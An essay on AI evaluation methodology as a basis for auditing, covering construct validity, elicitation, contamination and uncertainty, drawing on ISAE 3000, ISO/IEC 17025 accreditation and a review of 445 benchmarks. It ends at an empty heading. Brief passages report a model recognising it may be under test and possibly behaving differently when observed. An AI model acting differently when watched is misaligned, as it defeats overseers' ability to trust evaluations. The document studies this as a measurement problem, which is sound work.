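# Durable principles of AI evaluation methodology as a basis for auditing

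## Evaluation principles and audit criteria

An AI evaluation gives an AI system tasks and scores the results to support a claim about the system, for instance that it can write working software or that it cannot help a novice make a weapon. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and other people rely on the results. An audit checks such claims. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. An auditor of an AI evaluation examines how well someone else tested the model and need not test it again.

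Such an auditor can draw on audit procedure and on technical knowledge of current evaluation tools. Audit procedure changes slowly; the international standard discussed below dates from 2013. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule) and the software that runs them may last only months before the tests become too easy for models or the answers leak. Between the two there may be principles of evaluation method that outlast any particular tool. If those principles are specific enough, a profession could examine its auditors on them and judge evaluations by them. If they are not, AI auditors have only procedure, which is not enough to tell a good test from a bad one, and technical knowledge that soon goes out of date.

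### One test result, three layers

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 60% of 200 short hacking exercises. The developer concludes that the model's hacking skill is still below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards.

Some of an auditor's questions about a reported result, such as 120 of 200 tasks solved, are general audit procedure and have nothing to do with AI. The auditor asks whether the person who signed the report stood to gain from the result, whether the logs cover all 200 tasks and show 120 solved, and whether anyone could have altered the records afterwards. The same auditor would ask much the same about a warehouse's stock count.

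Other questions need someone who knows the software. The auditor may have to find out which release of the task set the testers used, whether the harness (the software around the model, which supplies prompts, tools and memory) cut off long runs, and whether the scoring script rejects correct answers that contain a stray space. A fault in any of these can make the score invalid, but the knowledge needed to find it becomes outdated as the software changes.

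The remaining questions are about method. Do the 200 exercises measure hacking skill, or something narrower? How hard did the testers try to get the model's best performance? Could the model have already seen the solutions? How much might the 60% result have changed with a different set of tasks? The same four questions would apply to a new model and a new task set. An auditor who had never learned to ask them could approve a worthless result because the paperwork was in order.

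### Four candidate principles

Each of those questions has a principle behind it, and the first is to measure what you claim to measure. A construct is the abstract property a test is meant to measure, such as hacking skill, and construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) criticises the measurement work in evaluating generative AI for lacking scientific rigour, and proposes defining what to measure, and why, separately from how to measure it. One of its examples is a pair of benchmarks that both claim to measure stereotyping by language models but implement very different understandings of it.

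Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools, settings or further training that brings out what a model can do, and testers should record how much of it they did. This matters most when they claim that a model *cannot* do something, because the model may have failed only because they made too little effort at elicitation. Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) gives some older examples of how testing choices affect results. Relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1) could shift accuracy by about five percentage points. The ranking of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, also depended on who prompted them and how. Google's Gemini Ultra set a record with one prompting technique, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher when both models used another. Within days, Microsoft narrowly beat the record with a third technique.

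Testers also have to keep the answers away from the model. Contamination occurs when access to test items or solutions, in training or during the test itself, makes a model's score misleading. The usual defence is a held-out set of items that testers keep out of training and don't use to tune the evaluation.

The last principle is to report uncertainty. If the 200 tasks are independent random draws from a larger pool, the standard error of the 60% is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 53% to 67%, meaning that intervals computed this way would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. If the developer's policy set the limit at 65%, an auditor could not conclude from this result that the model was below it.

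### What makes a criterion suitable

Calling these ideas principles does not yet make them usable in an audit. An auditor needs audit criteria: stated requirements to compare the evidence with. For audits and similar work on subjects other than past financial information, accountants have an international standard, IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. It defines criteria as the "benchmarks" for measuring the subject matter, in the everyday sense of yardsticks rather than test sets, and it sets out five characteristics that suitable criteria must have:

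- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- Completeness: they leave out no factor that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: the resulting information is free from bias.
- Understandability: the intended users can understand that information.

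"The developer shall make reasonable efforts to bring out the model's full capability" would be a bad criterion for the hacking test. It is unreliable because one auditor would accept an afternoon of prompt-writing, while another would insist on further training of the model. The IAASB also rules out vague descriptions of expectations.

A better criterion would require the developer to report, for each score, the number of attempts per task, the time and computing budget per attempt, the tools available to the model, any further training, and every prompt and harness the testers tried, including those that scored worse. The file would also have to contain the logs. This criterion is relevant because a reader needs these facts to judge whether 60% is near the best the model can do. It covers the main forms of elicitation and applies whether or not the score is flattering, and a reader can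 follow it with a little help. Two auditors with the logs should also agree on whether the developer complied.

A developer could still pass the better criterion by trying two weak prompts and reporting both in full. The criterion is more reliable because it no longer covers whether the developer tried hard enough, which is what the reader most wants to know. The IAASB leaves the relative weight of the five characteristics to professional judgement, so its standard does not specify how much of one to give up for another.

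IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable, unless something indicates otherwise, if they are relevant to users' needs and come from law or regulation, or from recognised expert bodies that follow a transparent process. Without such criteria, the auditor has more work to do to assess suitability. An auditor who finds before accepting the work that the criteria are unsuitable, and cannot get them changed, must normally refuse it as an assurance engagement. An auditor who finds this out later must consider withdrawing, or else issue a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer. The standard also separates assurance skills, such as planning and gathering evidence, from expertise in the subject, and requires the partner in charge to have enough of both to take responsibility for the conclusion. The four principles are part of subject expertise, so general audit training does not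 cover them.

### Two tests for a principle

This reference applies two tests of its own to each case it examines.

A durable principle names no tool and still separates good practice from bad after the tools are replaced. "Test on items that neither the model nor the people tuning it have seen" meets this standard. "Use the private half of this benchmark" does not, because it no longer applies once evaluators abandon the benchmark. "Evaluate with care" would survive any change of tools, but it is too vague to separate good practice from bad.

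A principle is auditable if two competent auditors with the same file would reach the same finding. (Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for a property of AI systems instead.) This test is close to the IAASB's idea of reliability. It is closer still to the definition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which describes audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions that enable an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence.

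A single yes or no would hide too much here, because auditors may agree about one part of a principle and disagree about another. So the test divides according to what the auditor does. In a presence check the auditor looks for a required document or step. In a re-performance check the auditor repeats a step to see whether it gives the reported result. In an adequacy check the auditor judges whether what the testers did was enough for the claim. Applied to the hacking test, the checks look like this:

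| Principle | Presence | Re-performance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure what you claim | The testers define hacking skill and explain why these tasks stand for it | A second expert sorts a sample of tasks by the skill they need and compares the result with the testers' sorting | Do the tasks cover enough of the skill? |
| Record elicitation | The testers list attempts, budgets, tools and prompts | The auditor reruns the best set-up and looks for a similar score | Would a determined outsider get much more out of the model? |
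| Keep answers away | The testers describe their search for leaks | The auditor repeats the search, or compares scores on old and fresh tasks | Would the search have caught a leak big enough to matter? |
| Report uncertainty | The testers give an interval and their method | The auditor recomputes it from the raw results | Does the interval include the errors that matter for this claim? |

Auditors should nearly always agree in the presence column. Agreement on re-performance depends on access to the model and the data, and on a margin fixed in advance, since a model's answers can vary from run to run. Two careful auditors can read the same file and still disagree on adequacy, and the developer's conclusion about safeguards depends on that column.

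### Whether to write the principles down now

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for a "science of evals" in January 2024. It described three stages of a technical field's development: a nascent stage with few agreed practices, a maturing stage with informal norms, and a mature stage with formal standards and statistical confidence estimates. Only the last is "ready for law", and Apollo considered AI evaluation nascent. It compared the field with aviation, which it considered mature only after about 1960. But its example of an early agreement on basic standards is the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, so by Apollo's account some basic rules became law more than thirty years before aviation matured.

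Supporters of early codification can also argue that much of the method already exists in older fields. *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024), a newsletter, supported Apollo's message but added comments on history and "reinventing the wheel". In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from transport, aerospace and pharmaceutical engineering. They conclude that metrics must apply to real-world performance, that people must keep refining them, and that the field must establish institutions and norms for evaluation. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems’ Capabilities* comes closer to a code by proposing one framework meant to let people compare very different evaluations and question their reliability and validity. None of these works contains a finished set of audit criteria, but they suggest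 that the general questions are stable enough to write down.

The opposing view is that the field is too young. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists evaluation protocols that different organisations could share as future work, partly because simple choices in experimental design can produce very different results about an AI system's values. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes AI evaluation as an "emerging science and immature field". Its most telling example is Apollo's own testing of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model often stated that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Apollo's published questions of 2024 did not mention models that recognise a test, so a detailed checklist built from them would have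 missed the problem. The principle "measure what you claim to measure" does cover it, because a test of behaviour under observation is weak evidence of behaviour without observation.

A premature code could also do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of software for analysing DNA evidence, cites research in which broad or vague standards failed to ensure adequate audits and lent credibility to inadequate systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that rigid standards can turn audits into box-ticking, while loose ones can let companies shop for a favourable opinion. It proposes keeping the goals general, as the US regulator of company auditors does, and inspecting the quality of audits, for example by having a second auditor repeat one with the same access.

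The objection that AI evaluation is immature is strong against fixed protocols and pass marks, but weaker against the four principles, because the failures so far illustrate these principles more than they refute them. The objection applies fully to the adequacy check, because nobody can yet say in general how much elicitation or how broad a set of tasks is enough.

### The Illinois and California laws

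The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) requires large frontier developers to retain an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

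The section of the Act that creates this duty names no criteria for evaluations. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Developers must publish a framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and incorporate national and international standards, so any criteria for evaluations will have to come from the developers' own documents or from outside bodies. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarises the audit as a check of compliance with the framework requirements. The Act's wording seems broader, because it covers the requirements of the whole section, which also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor applying that prohibition may have to decide whether a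 statement such as "60% of 200 tasks" is misleading, which is an adequacy check.

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. CIO Dive reported that one, Senate Bill 813, sets out how third-party verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without being registered. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law.

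The registry law specifies no evaluation criteria either. Registered auditors must work to "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also tell the state which standards they apply and describe the basis for any claim that their protocols are accurate, reliable or valid. Their reports must disclose material gaps in evidence and access. According to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft "premature" because it lacked objective standards. The enacted text still leaves that gap for each auditor to fill. Licensed accountants may meet the reporting and independence rules through their profession's own standards, provided the report covers the required subject matter.

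## Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025

A customer who sends a water sample to a laboratory usually cannot tell whether the lead result is right. To address this problem, an accreditation body examines the laboratory and formally recognises it as competent to carry out particular tests. The criteria come from ISO/IEC 17025, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1999. The standard covers laboratories in very different fields. It contains no test methods but requires each laboratory to justify the methods it uses, so it is a working example of the middle layer between audit procedure and particular tools.

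The current edition of ISO/IEC 17025 dates from 2017. The *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2017), from the American accreditation body PJLA, turns the standard's clauses into questions for assessors. An auditor of AI evaluations would also have to examine the subjects of three of these clauses: methods (7.2), uncertainty (7.6) and whether results stay valid (7.7).

### Methods (clause 7.2)

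A laboratory that uses a published standard method as written only has to verify beforehand that it can achieve the required performance. If it develops its own method, modifies a standard one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must validate the method. *Procedures and General Requirements* (2001), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that a method meets the requirements for a specific intended use.

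The laboratory decides how to do this. PJLA lists six techniques, which a laboratory can use alone or together:

- measuring bias and precision with reference materials
- systematically assessing the factors that influence the result
- varying controlled conditions, such as an incubator's temperature, to see whether the result holds
- comparing results with those of other validated methods
- comparing results with other laboratories
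- evaluating uncertainty from theory and practical experience

The laboratory must keep records of the validation procedure, the requirements, the method's performance characteristics (such as its detection limit), and the results, along with a statement on the method's validity and fitness for the intended use. If it later changes the method in a way that affects the original validation, it must validate the method again.

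The standard is vague about how much validation is enough. It requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary" for the application, and accreditation bodies have had to add to this wording. The Standards Council of Canada (2024) issued a 14-page document on clause 7.2 for laboratories in all fields. *A011*, from Luxembourg's accreditation body OLAS, makes accreditation conditional on the laboratory having completed the validation by the time of the audit. European Accreditation's *Question on Validation / Verification of methods* addresses a gap in the wording about which methods count as standard, which matters if standard methods need only verification. The clause has lasted, but assessors need more detailed documents to apply it consistently.

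Under these rules, most AI evaluations would need full validation. For example, a developer's own set of hacking tasks is a laboratory-developed method, and a public benchmark run with a new harness is a modified method.

### Uncertainty (clause 7.6)

A laboratory must identify what contributes to the uncertainty of its results and account for every significant contribution, including any from sampling. It may choose the method of analysis. If a test method does not allow a rigorous calculation, the laboratory must estimate the uncertainty from theory or experience. A laboratory has done enough if it follows a well-recognised method that already limits the main sources of uncertainty and specifies how to present the results.

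A test report must state the measurement uncertainty only when it matters to the validity or use of the result, when the customer asks for it, or when it affects whether the item meets a specified limit.

For that last case, the standard adds a requirement that AI evaluation could borrow. If a customer wants a verdict such as pass or fail, the laboratory must define a decision rule, which sets out how the verdict accounts for uncertainty. The laboratory must agree the rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. In the earlier hacking example, the model scored 60%, with an interval of roughly 53% to 67%, against a policy limit of 65%. The model is below the limit if the rule compares only the score with it, but the developer cannot claim this if the rule requires the whole interval to lie below the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 does not prescribe either rule, but a laboratory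 could not wait until it had the score and then choose the rule that suited it.

### Validity of results (clause 7.7)

A method can drift after the laboratory validates it, so the laboratory must monitor its results and record the data so that trends are detectable. PJLA lists eleven ways to do this, to use where appropriate, including repeating tests, retesting items the laboratory has kept, and testing blind samples, whose true values the analyst does not know. Blind samples serve much the same purpose as held-out test items in AI, except that the answers must be hidden from the tester rather than from the system under test.

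The list also includes the control chart, on which a laboratory plots repeated measurements of the same stable material against limits set in advance. Nordtest's *Internal Quality Control* (2026) is the sixth edition of the Nordic handbook on these charts, which began in the 1980s as a guide for water laboratories. Instruments have changed a great deal since then, but the chart still works because it does not depend on how an instrument produces its numbers.

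The laboratory must also compare its results with those of other laboratories, where available and appropriate. It can do this through proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends out test items and judges the results against criteria set beforehand, or through other kinds of comparison. When monitoring data fall outside the laboratory's predefined criteria, it must act to keep incorrect results out of its reports.

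### An assessment from application to decision

NIST runs an accreditation programme called NVLAP, and NIST (2020) describes its procedure in detail. Suppose a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water applies to an accreditation body that works the same way.

The laboratory first states the scope of accreditation it wants, which for testing lists the materials, methods and tests. It might apply, for example, for accreditation to test for lead in drinking water by one named method. That accreditation would not be evidence that it can detect pesticides.

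The accreditation body then chooses an assessor whose knowledge and experience match the scope. The laboratory may object if there is a conflict of interest. The assessor reads the laboratory's documents and visits for one to five days, using a checklist so that different laboratories get comparable assessments. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working Document* (2024), a more recent checklist, has the assessor mark each clause as conforming, nonconforming or not applicable and record the evidence. PJLA instructs its assessors to assess against the standard, not the checklist.

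During the visit, the assessor interviews staff, inspects equipment and records, and may watch a test. A checklist for one of NIST's programmes requires the laboratory to be ready to demonstrate any test methods the assessor selects, so the laboratory cannot prepare just one.

Most fields of accreditation also have proficiency testing requirements. Imagine that an organiser sends the same water to 30 laboratories. A common way to score each of them is

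z = (laboratory result − assigned value) / standard deviation for the assessment

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true value. The standard deviation for the assessment represents the spread the organiser considers acceptable. If the assigned value is 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre, the standard deviation is 0.8 and the laboratory reports 12.0, then z = (12.0 − 10.0) / 0.8 = 2.5. By a common convention, scores between −2 and 2 are satisfactory, scores of 3 or more in either direction are unsatisfactory, and those in between, including this laboratory's 2.5, are a warning.

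Anyone can recompute that score, but it depends on a judgement about how accurate a lead test should be. The same error of 2 micrograms gives a satisfactory z = 1.6 if the standard deviation is set at 1.25, but a clear failure, z = 4, if it is set at 0.5. The organiser can make that judgement once, in advance, for all participants, so assessors don't have to argue about it in each laboratory.

At the end of the visit, the assessor reviews the findings with the laboratory and leaves a written report. Under NVLAP's rules, the laboratory has 30 days to respond to each nonconformity with a root cause analysis and evidence of a correction, or with a plan if the correction will take longer. Unsatisfactory participation in proficiency testing counts as a nonconformity. NIST grants initial accreditation only after the laboratory has resolved all nonconformities. It visits again in the first year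 and every two years after that, and may also make unannounced visits.

### The 1999, 2005 and 2017 editions

NIST's 2001 handbook reproduces the requirements of the 1999 edition, so they can be compared directly with later editions. NIST's *Changes to ISO/IEC 17025* lists the revisions for the 2005 edition.

| Requirement | 1999 | 2005 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate non-standard and modified methods | Required, "as extensive as is necessary" | Unchanged | Required in the same words, with fuller records |
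| Evaluate the uncertainty of tests | Required, with a reasonable estimate where rigorous calculation is impossible | Unchanged | Required, and sampling named as a possible source |
| Monitor the validity of results | Required, with five suggested ways | New duty to act when data fall outside set criteria | Required, with eleven suggested ways and the duty to act |
| Compare results with other laboratories | One of the five suggestions | Unchanged | Required where available and appropriate |

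None of the core requirements on method disappeared in 18 years. Two became stricter: laboratories now have to act on bad monitoring data, and comparison with other laboratories is no longer just a suggestion. Most of the changes in 2005 concerned management, such as customer feedback and internal communication. According to Quality Magazine's *Updating ISO/IEC 17025*, that revision happened because ISO had updated ISO 9001, its general quality-management standard, which shared some requirements with ISO/IEC 17025. The principles also predate 1999. When the standard replaced an earlier guide, NIST told accredited laboratories that the technical requirements were more detailed but that most of the concepts were not new to them.

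Detailed technical requirements change more than general ones. When NIST (2024) revised its handbook for calibration laboratories, it made a few changes to the requirements for all laboratories and larger changes to the annexes on particular technical fields.

### Where AI evaluation differs from chemistry

Chemists can check a laboratory's results with a certified reference material, which has a certified value and a stated uncertainty. Laboratories must also be able to trace their results, normally to the International System of Units, through an unbroken chain of calibrations. AI evaluators cannot get a model with a certified level of hacking skill, and the percentage of tasks solved is not a unit in the same sense because its meaning changes with the tasks.

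ISO/IEC 17025 still allows accreditation where traceability to SI units is technically impossible, provided the laboratory uses another appropriate reference, such as a clearly described consensus standard accepted as fit for the intended use and supported by suitable comparisons. AI evaluators could build a similar reference from a fixed model, task set and harness. Suppose a dozen laboratories run the same combination and their pooled result is 60%. The organiser sets the standard deviation at 2 percentage points because repeated runs vary by about that much. A laboratory that reports 54% is three standard deviations below the pooled result (z = −3) and has to find the cause, which might be that its computers cut off long runs.

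Such an exercise would catch careless laboratories but miss any error that all the laboratories share. If the common scoring script rejects correct answers, all twelve laboratories can agree closely on a score that is too low. They would also agree if the tasks measured something much narrower than hacking skill. An assigned value from an independent reference could expose a shared error, but AI evaluation mostly lacks such values.

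Elicitation is also harder to check. Chemists face a related problem when acid doesn't dissolve all the lead in a soil sample, which makes the reading too low. They can add a known amount of lead to part of the sample and measure how much the method recovers. Evaluators can seldom add a known amount of skill to a model, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Unlike a soil sample, a model may also behave differently if it recognises the test.

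NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considers several of these matters unsolved. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many evaluations do not precisely state what they have measured. Their open questions include how to establish construct validity, determine the overlap between training data and test items, and quantify the sources of uncertainty. An assessor could still apply clause 7.2 to an AI laboratory today by checking that a validation exists and repeating parts of it. But the assessor would often have to rely on personal judgement to decide whether the validation was good enough, whereas chemistry has settled ways to judge this.

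### Accredited AI testing and the ISO/IEC 42119 series

Some laboratories are already accredited for kinds of testing related to AI evaluation. In South Korea, LG Electronics has a laboratory accredited to test software quality and functional safety, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Electronics SW Certified Testing Lab Conducts Functional Safety Tests*. In a case closer to AI, NVLAP accredited the biometrics laboratory BixeLab for bias testing under ISO/IEC 19795-10, a 2024 standard, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*. Biometric testing suits accreditation better than most evaluation of general-purpose models because the testers know whose face is in each picture, so they can count errors and compare the rates between groups.

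ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is the standard for AI management systems. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has accredited the standards company BSI to certify organisations against it. Such a certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and does not establish that anyone there can test a model. NIST made the same distinction for laboratories in 2001, when it wrote that registration under ISO 9001 does not by itself demonstrate competence to produce technically valid results.

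ISO and IEC are also writing a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. In November 2025 ISO (2025) published Part 2, an overview, as a technical specification, which is a document for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. It applies an existing series on software testing to AI systems and uses a system's risks to identify suitable test practices. This can help a laboratory choose its techniques, but a scope of accreditation has to name a method for measuring a particular capability, and the overview does not provide one. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* nevertheless reports an expectation that accredited testing will use it.

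Part 3 covers verification and validation analysis of AI systems, including formal methods, simulation and evaluation. It reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026 (ISO, 2026), and ISO's catalogue lists it as a final draft (ISO, 2026).

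## Construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks

AI evaluators borrowed the term "construct validity" from psychologists. Neither field has a certified reference to check its tests against, so psychologists had to find other ways to show that an anxiety test measures anxiety.

### Validity theory since 1955

The question predates the term "construct validity". In 1927 the psychologist Kelley described it as "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure", according to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*. Psychologists of the time usually answered it by comparing test scores with some outcome, or criterion. If a test estimated the criterion accurately, they called it valid for that criterion.

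This is enough for an employer who gives applicants a puzzle with blocks, because the employer only cares whether the score predicts good work. It doesn't help when no available outcome is a good enough standard, as with anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, set out four types of validity that a committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished:

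- Predictive validity: scores correlate with a criterion that the tester measures later.
- Concurrent validity: scores correlate with a criterion measured at about the same time.
- Content validity: the test items are a systematic sample from a defined universe of items.
- Construct validity: the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of an attribute that no criterion or set of items fully defines.

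They illustrate the last type with an imaginary test, X, meant to measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. But X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students could sweat too. In further studies, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The correlations with other signs of anxiety are convergent evidence, while the very weak correlation with career aims is discriminant evidence, because a test of ambition should have shown a stronger one.

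Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, merged these types into one, treating content, prediction and the rest as evidence for a single judgement about what a score means. Validity then belongs to an interpretation of the score, not to the test itself, so the same test can support a modest interpretation but not a bolder one. Messick describes two main threats. Construct underrepresentation means that the test misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. On a test of subject knowledge, for instance, heavy reading demands can lower a poor reader's score, while a passage that some pupils already know can raise theirs. Contamination of an AI benchmark can raise a model's score in the same way, because the model has already seen test material in training.

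Validity is also "a matter of degree, not all or none", as Messick wrote in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990). Kane made this view more practical in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). In his approach, the tester writes out the chain of inferences from the score to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each inference. More ambitious conclusions need more evidence. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's framework, recommends concentrating on the most questionable assumptions in the chain.

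Three American organisations, one each for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, have jointly prepared testing standards since 1966. *History of the Standards* lists further editions in 1974, 1985, 1999 and 2014. A committee was named in June 2024 to revise the 2014 edition, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024).

Kelley's question stayed the same over these seventy years, as did most of the kinds of evidence that psychologists accept as an answer. They mainly changed how they organise the evidence and what they call valid. They still disagree about what "validity" should cover. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that it covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. In the earlier hacking test, for example, proof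 that the 200 tasks measure hacking skill would not show that 65% is the right limit for extra safeguards.

Psychologists have not settled how much evidence is enough either. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) says it is unclear which criteria a measure must meet to have construct validity. So although the principle is durable, AI auditors cannot take a passing threshold from psychology.

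### The review

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well AI researchers deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened these and left 522. In a trial on 50 articles, the model had kept eight of the nine that a human screener kept, plus two that the human rejected. Reviewers then checked the 522 by hand and included 445.

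Twenty-nine experts reviewed the benchmarks. For each benchmark, one of them filled in a codebook, a fixed set of questions about the task, the scoring metric, the claims and the phenomenon the authors wanted to measure. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first reviewer checked the result.

About 78% of the articles defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of properties such as "harmlessness" often are. So roughly 59% of all the articles had either a contested definition or none. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) illustrates the problem with mathematical ability. A software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinking. A benchmark that doesn't define mathematical ability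 could suit either purpose or neither.

Many benchmark developers also used whatever test items were easy to get. This convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% of benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. (The paper's recommendations mention only the 27.0%.) Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it performs on larger ones. Only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

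Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity.

All these figures come from peer-reviewed conference papers. They leave out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, so they may not hold for developers' own safety tests.

### Agreement between reviewers

Two reviewers independently filled in the codebook for a random sample of 46 papers, which is similar to testing whether two auditors with the same file would reach the same finding. On average, the reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time across 30 questions.

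Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Bean and colleagues corrected for this with the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the observed agreement and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected if two people picked answers at random. The mean was 0.524, which the paper describes as moderate.

Agreement was surprisingly low on some individual questions. The reviewers agreed on only 53.7% of papers when judging whether a paper explicitly defines its phenomenon, even though this looks like a simple presence check. With two possible answers, κ = (0.537 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.07. Agreement was also low on how the benchmark's items were sampled (κ = 0.122) and how closely the task resembled real use (κ = 0.146). For whether a paper assessed its own benchmark's validity, κ was 0.305.

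High values also need careful interpretation. Reviewers agreed 92.7% of the time on whether a paper's claims stayed within its definition, which gives κ = 0.854. Across the whole review, 435 answers to this question were "yes" and only 18 were "no". Two people guessing in those proportions would agree about 92% of the time, so the observed agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers could recognise an overblown claim.

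The sample was small, and the reviewers were answering research questions without the detailed guidance that accreditation bodies give their assessors. Still, the result suggests that "the testers define the construct" is too loose for an audit criterion, because readers will disagree about whether a passing description counts as a definition. A stricter criterion would require the testers to mark the sentence they rely on as their definition. Auditors could then agree that a definition exists, even if they disagreed about its quality.

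### Checking the claim "this model reasons mathematically"

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. The checklist has 27 items in the main text, and the appendix adds an item on ways to improve models' scores.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 95% of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, and concludes that the model reasons mathematically. The table applies all 28 items to this claim and groups them by the most demanding check each one needs.

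| Recommendation | Presence | Re-performance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | The testers say what they leave out, such as proofs; they score sub-skills separately | | Is the definition of mathematical reasoning precise enough to test? |
| Measure only the phenomenon | | Rerun with a looser answer format; mark a sample by hand to check the scoring script | Do the controls deal with unrelated skills, such as reading? |
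| Construct a representative dataset | The test includes reworded versions of problems | Solve a sample of problems to check the answer key | Do the problems represent everything the definition covers? |
| Acknowledge limitations of reused data | The testers say whether they adapted an older dataset; they report its strengths and limitations | Compare scores on the old and new versions | Do the changes improve validity? |
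| Prepare for contamination | A held-out set exists | Repeat the leak tests; repeat the search for source material in training data | |
| Use statistical methods | For subjective answers, the metric reflects variation between raters | Recompute the statistical power; recompute the uncertainty | Have the testers dealt with bias in their choice of human raters? |
| Conduct an error analysis | The testers describe common errors; they discuss any scoring bias; they try or propose ways to raise scores | A second expert sorts the wrong answers by cause | |
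| Justify construct validity | The testers compare the benchmark with similar ones; they discuss its limitations | | Is the benchmark relevant to real uses? Do the task and metric follow from the definition? |

Twelve items need only a presence check, nine need re-performance and seven need a judgement of adequacy, though another auditor might classify a few differently. Five items don't apply to GSM8K, because its problems were written from scratch and each has one correct answer.

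Bean and colleagues assessed GSM8K against their own recommendations. The GSM8K paper describes both the problems and the ability they are meant to test. It attributes their difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but Bean and colleagues would also measure how much each contributes. Arithmetic slips can lower a score too. The GSM8K team gave its own model a calculator for this reason but did not build one into the benchmark, so other testers' set-ups may differ. The team did no error analysis. Other researchers later found that models did significantly worse on new, similar questions, which probably means that the original questions had leaked into training data.

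According to the paper, GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but any wider claim about logical reasoning needs more explanation. Given the same score and documents, an auditor could therefore accept the claim "this model solves grade-school word problems", subject to the contamination problem, but reject the claim "this model reasons mathematically".

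An audit would also have to ask for this material specifically, because a paper can be published without anyone having asked for it. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares 22 recurring concerns about evaluation with the checklists that authors complete for two major groups of conferences, ACL and NeurIPS. Neither checklist has an item on construct validity.

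### A complete file with a weak justification

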